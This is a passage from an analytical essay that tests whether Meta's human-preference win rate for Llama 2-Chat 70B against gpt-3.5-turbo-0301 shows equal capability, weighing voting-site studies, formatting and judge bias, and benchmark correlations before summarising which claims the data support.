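What people reward may also change as a conversation goes on. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After adjusting for model strength and other formatting, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after several turns. Between two otherwise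 even models, those odds correspond to win rates of 56.5% and 51.8%.

Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. But the result fits the idea that a neat layout matters less to someone who has been working with the answers for a while. Laban and colleagues' simulated conversations are stronger evidence against the premise, because the ranking of some pairs of models reversed when a task was spread over several messages.

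### The tested setup and the product

Meta tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 with Meta's own system prompt and limited the length of conversations. Few people probably used ChatGPT under those conditions, so the comparison doesn't match the product most people used. This mismatch may have hurt Llama 2-Chat, whose win rate rose from 36% to 44% when Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt. Testing ChatGPT through OpenAI's website could have produced a different win rate again.

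*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research that found large changes between March and June 2023 in how ChatGPT's underlying model handled certain tasks. A near-even win rate against the March version therefore doesn't show that a model was as good as the ChatGPT people used in July. Llama 2-Chat's weights stay the same once downloaded, so anyone can still test the same model, although someone running the 7-billion-parameter version can't rely on a result for the 70-billion one.

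### Preference and capability

A near-even win rate would show equal capability if judges noticed every important error and judged answers on nothing else. The clearest counterexample is the set of imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues trained. Crowd workers liked these models' answers, but the models did poorly on tests with right answers. Summarizing more recent research, Jung and colleagues write that preference tests do little to enforce factual correctness and favor answers that seem helpful.

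The length and formatting of a model's answers can greatly affect its rank. On 27 July 2026, Compar:IA's public leaderboard ranked GPT-5.3 47th by raw votes and first after an adjustment for both. The same adjustment moved Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because clear formatting may be part of a good answer. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusting for formatting brought their own ranking closer to the results of outside benchmarks.

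A preference is also relative, so it can't show whether either answer was good. Chatbot Arena lets voters say that both are bad. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 votes there, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change, and found that voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time on average. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, this share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as better models appeared.

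Meta's annotators could rate two answers of equal quality only as "About the same", so the 31.5% of comparisons that tied could include pairs of excellent answers and pairs of useless ones. This is a problem for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, though not for someone who has to pick one of the two models.

### The best case for the win rate

Benchmarks can miss what makes a chatbot worth using. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on each of 12 collections of instructions and two mixtures of them. The version trained on FLAN V2's standard language tasks had the highest score on MMLU's exam questions, 50.6%. But GPT-4 preferred its answers to open-ended requests over those of an older OpenAI model only 3.2% of the time. Someone who chose by MMLU alone would have ended up with a very poor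 chatbot, a problem that a broad preference test would have caught.

Meta's result is also evidence that the two models score close to evenly on prompts of this kind. Counting each tie as half a win, Llama 2-Chat's score has a 95% interval of roughly 50.5% to 53.0%. Even if related prompts made that interval twice as wide, a score five points above or below 50% would be unlikely.

Relative verdicts are also stable over time. In 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.91 points a month, but Chen and colleagues found no trend in how often the stronger model won among votes that picked a winner. If Meta had asked its annotators to rate each answer as acceptable or not, the result would have depended more on the answers they were used to in 2023.

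Meta was open about the limits of its evaluation. The paper's introduction says that the models appear to be on par with some closed ones, "at least on the human evaluations we performed". Readers can see from this disclosure which premises Meta left untested, but it doesn't make those premises true.

A defender of the win rate can also point out that different evaluations often rank models similarly. If a human comparison and a set of exams give similar rankings despite having different weaknesses, neither result is likely to be due to the particular questions asked.

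### Four Llama 2-Chat models and 160 benchmarks

Schaeffer and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested that agreement directly. Their annotators compared four sizes of Llama 2-Chat, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the same version of ChatGPT that Meta had used. The study's 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples covered much of what the original comparison lacked, including code and reasoning. People also held conversations of 3 to 15 turns with the models, and annotators compared whole conversations instead of only the last replies.

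Schaeffer and colleagues used these ratings to calculate 55 scores for each Llama model, one for each kind of request. They also ran the four models on standard benchmarks, which gave 160 more scores per model. They then calculated how closely each benchmark score followed each human score across the four models.

Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human scores, as did average scores in every broad area, and three measures of correlation gave similar results. The best predictors included parts of MMLU, such as nutrition and sociology, and several tests of common sense and reading. Schaeffer and colleagues could also predict one model's human scores fairly well from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three.

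The exceptions fell into two groups:

- On safety and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, the correlation with most benchmarks was negative. The models that did better on benchmarks tended to do worse against ChatGPT.
- On language assistance and open question answering, there was little correlation either way. A further analysis in the appendix put conversations about code in the uncorrelated group as well.

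Two of these exceptions, language assistance and code, matter for Meta's claim because ChatGPT had beaten Llama 2-Chat 70B in the first and Meta had left out the second. Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain the result for code. Perhaps all four models lost to ChatGPT so often that the differences among them were mostly noise, or the annotators couldn't judge code reliably. In either case, we can't infer the missing coding result from the general agreement between benchmarks and preferences.

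Four models are also very few for a correlation. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, so it will exceed 0.8 one time in ten. The four models are not a random selection, either. Larger models in a family tend to do better at most things, so their scores on almost any two tests will be correlated. The number of parameters would probably correlate with both the benchmarks and the human scores, even though it doesn't measure helpfulness. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the small number of models may limit how far their findings generalize.

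### Agreement on order and agreement on margin

Even a perfect correlation among the four models would not show how far any of them was from ChatGPT. Adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, and so does multiplying every score by the same positive number:

correlation(x, a + b × y) = correlation(x, y), for any b above 0.

Suppose the four models scored 30%, 38%, 44% and 52% against ChatGPT, from smallest to largest. If each score were 15 points lower (15%, 23%, 29% and 37%), every benchmark would correlate with the scores exactly as well, but the largest model would lose badly to ChatGPT instead of being about level with it.

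Benchmarks can help measure the gap between an open model and ChatGPT only if both are tested. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their benchmarks only on the four Llama models, so their study doesn't test whether benchmarks and annotators agree on how Llama 2-Chat 70B compares with ChatGPT. Ivison and colleagues ran the same tests on both models, and ChatGPT scored higher on code, mathematics, reasoning and exam questions.

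A comparison across many developers gives a better idea of how often preferences and benchmarks agree. Zilinskas and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare Compar:IA's raw-vote ranking with several outside measures. The last column below converts each correlation into the share of model pairs that the two rankings would put in the same order, assuming normally distributed scores. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50% of pairs.

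| Outside measure | Models | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.75 | about 78% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks) | 38 | 0.72 | about 76% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | about 64% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.38 | about 63% |

The two coding figures are rough because they are based on a dozen models or fewer. The broader measures show real agreement, but also disagreement on about one pair of models in four, and that share must be higher among models that are nearly level. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fifth by raw votes on Compar:IA's public leaderboard and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15th, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above Gemini 2.5 Flash on Epoch's index, at 155 to 140.

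### Where preferences and benchmarks part

Wang and colleagues trained models that let us compare how well benchmark scores and win rates agree within one family and across different kinds of training. Their Tülu family came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of data. The 14 models with 13 billion parameters differed only in their training data. For each group, the table gives the correlation between benchmark scores and win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 open-ended requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The correlations are calculated from the published scores.

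| Benchmark | Four sizes of Tülu | 14 models of one size |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 0.87 | −0.61 |
| Python problems | 0.97 | 0.74 |

An evaluator with only the four Tülu models would have concluded that preferences and benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. Among models of one size, the agreement is much weaker, and for questions in several languages it is reversed. Schaeffer and colleagues found strong correlations using a design like the one in the middle column. A comparison of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT is more like the one in the right column, because different developers trained the two models in different ways.

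The order of two models can reverse from one test to another. One 13-billion-parameter model trained only on ShareGPT conversations beat the largest Tülu model on AlpacaEval but lost to it on all five benchmarks.

| Test | ShareGPT 13B | Tülu 65B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.3% | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 27.0% | 59.0% | 76.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.4% | 54.4% | 66.1% |
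| TyDiQA | 30.5% | 56.6% | 51.9% |
| Python problems, ten tries | 34.1% | 49.4% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 70.5% | 61.8% | 83.6% |

The 8.7-point lead on AlpacaEval is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts, but much of it may be due to the judge, GPT-4. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, the AlpacaEval win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers, so GPT-4 evidently favored long, varied answers or something that goes with them.

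Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that human preferences, as well as GPT-4's, failed to reflect differences in capability, but their evidence about people doesn't fully support this. The 18 researchers and students who judged answers to 332 requests put ChatGPT ahead of Tülu 65B and Tülu 65B ahead of Tülu 7B, the same order as on most of the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues write that the human results "largely correlate" with the other evaluations.

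The one reported conflict is between GPT-4 and the human judges. GPT-4 gave Tülu 7B a win rate of 48.6%, compared with 43.4% for a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. But the larger model scored about 15 to 35 points higher on every benchmark, and the human judges found its answers acceptable more often. They rated each answer on its own and accepted it only if it met the request without significant errors or repetition. This standard may have drawn their attention to mistakes that a judge choosing between two answers would overlook.

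The study is therefore a stronger objection to Meta's comparison judged by GPT-4, in which Llama 2-Chat won more than 60%, than to the 36% win rate from human annotators. The best evidence that people can be misled in the same way is still Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, which used crowd workers as raters.

### "Except in coding"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had early access to Meta's paper, qualified its claim in his review, *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023). He was convinced for the first time that an open model was on ChatGPT's level, "except in coding". He pointed out that StarCoder, an open coding model with 15 billion parameters, scored 40.8% on HumanEval's Python problems. Meta's paper reports 29.9% for the base version of Llama 2 70B.

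Lambert also repeated Meta's warnings about missing tasks and about final replies. Lambert advised wider error bars for near-even results because annotators agree less on them, but the ordinary margin of error already includes most of that disagreement.

Lambert's exception for coding was right but too narrow, because Meta's prompts had also left out reasoning. In July 2023, though, a reader had some grounds for thinking the two systems were even on mathematics. Meta's table showed Llama 2 70B almost level with GPT-3.5 on grade-school problems, and the common tests that found a wide gap came later that year. A careful reader could therefore accept near-parity on the evidence then available, but that evidence had to include benchmarks, because the win rate alone could not have revealed the weakness in coding.

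### The strongest claim the data support

Meta's suggestion that its models could replace closed ones was a reasonable hope for people who wanted stories, recommendations or everyday answers in English. But the comparison doesn't show that Meta's models could replace ChatGPT for its users in general, or that the two models were equally capable.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On 4,173 English prompts in five everyday categories, with no test of coding or reasoning, Meta's annotators preferred the next reply of Llama 2-Chat 70B about as often as that of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Both models had Meta's system prompt and 2,000-token limits. | Yes | Three annotators judged each pair on helpfulness, safety and honesty together. Llama 2-Chat won 36%, lost 32.5% and tied 31.5%. |
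| Llama 2-Chat 70B was as capable as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. | No | Equal preference can hide differences in skill, and ChatGPT was well ahead on code and mathematics when both models took the same tests. |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B could replace ChatGPT for the people who used it. | No | Meta tested neither the product itself nor a sample of its users' requests, and nobody rated how well either model completed a task over a whole conversation. |
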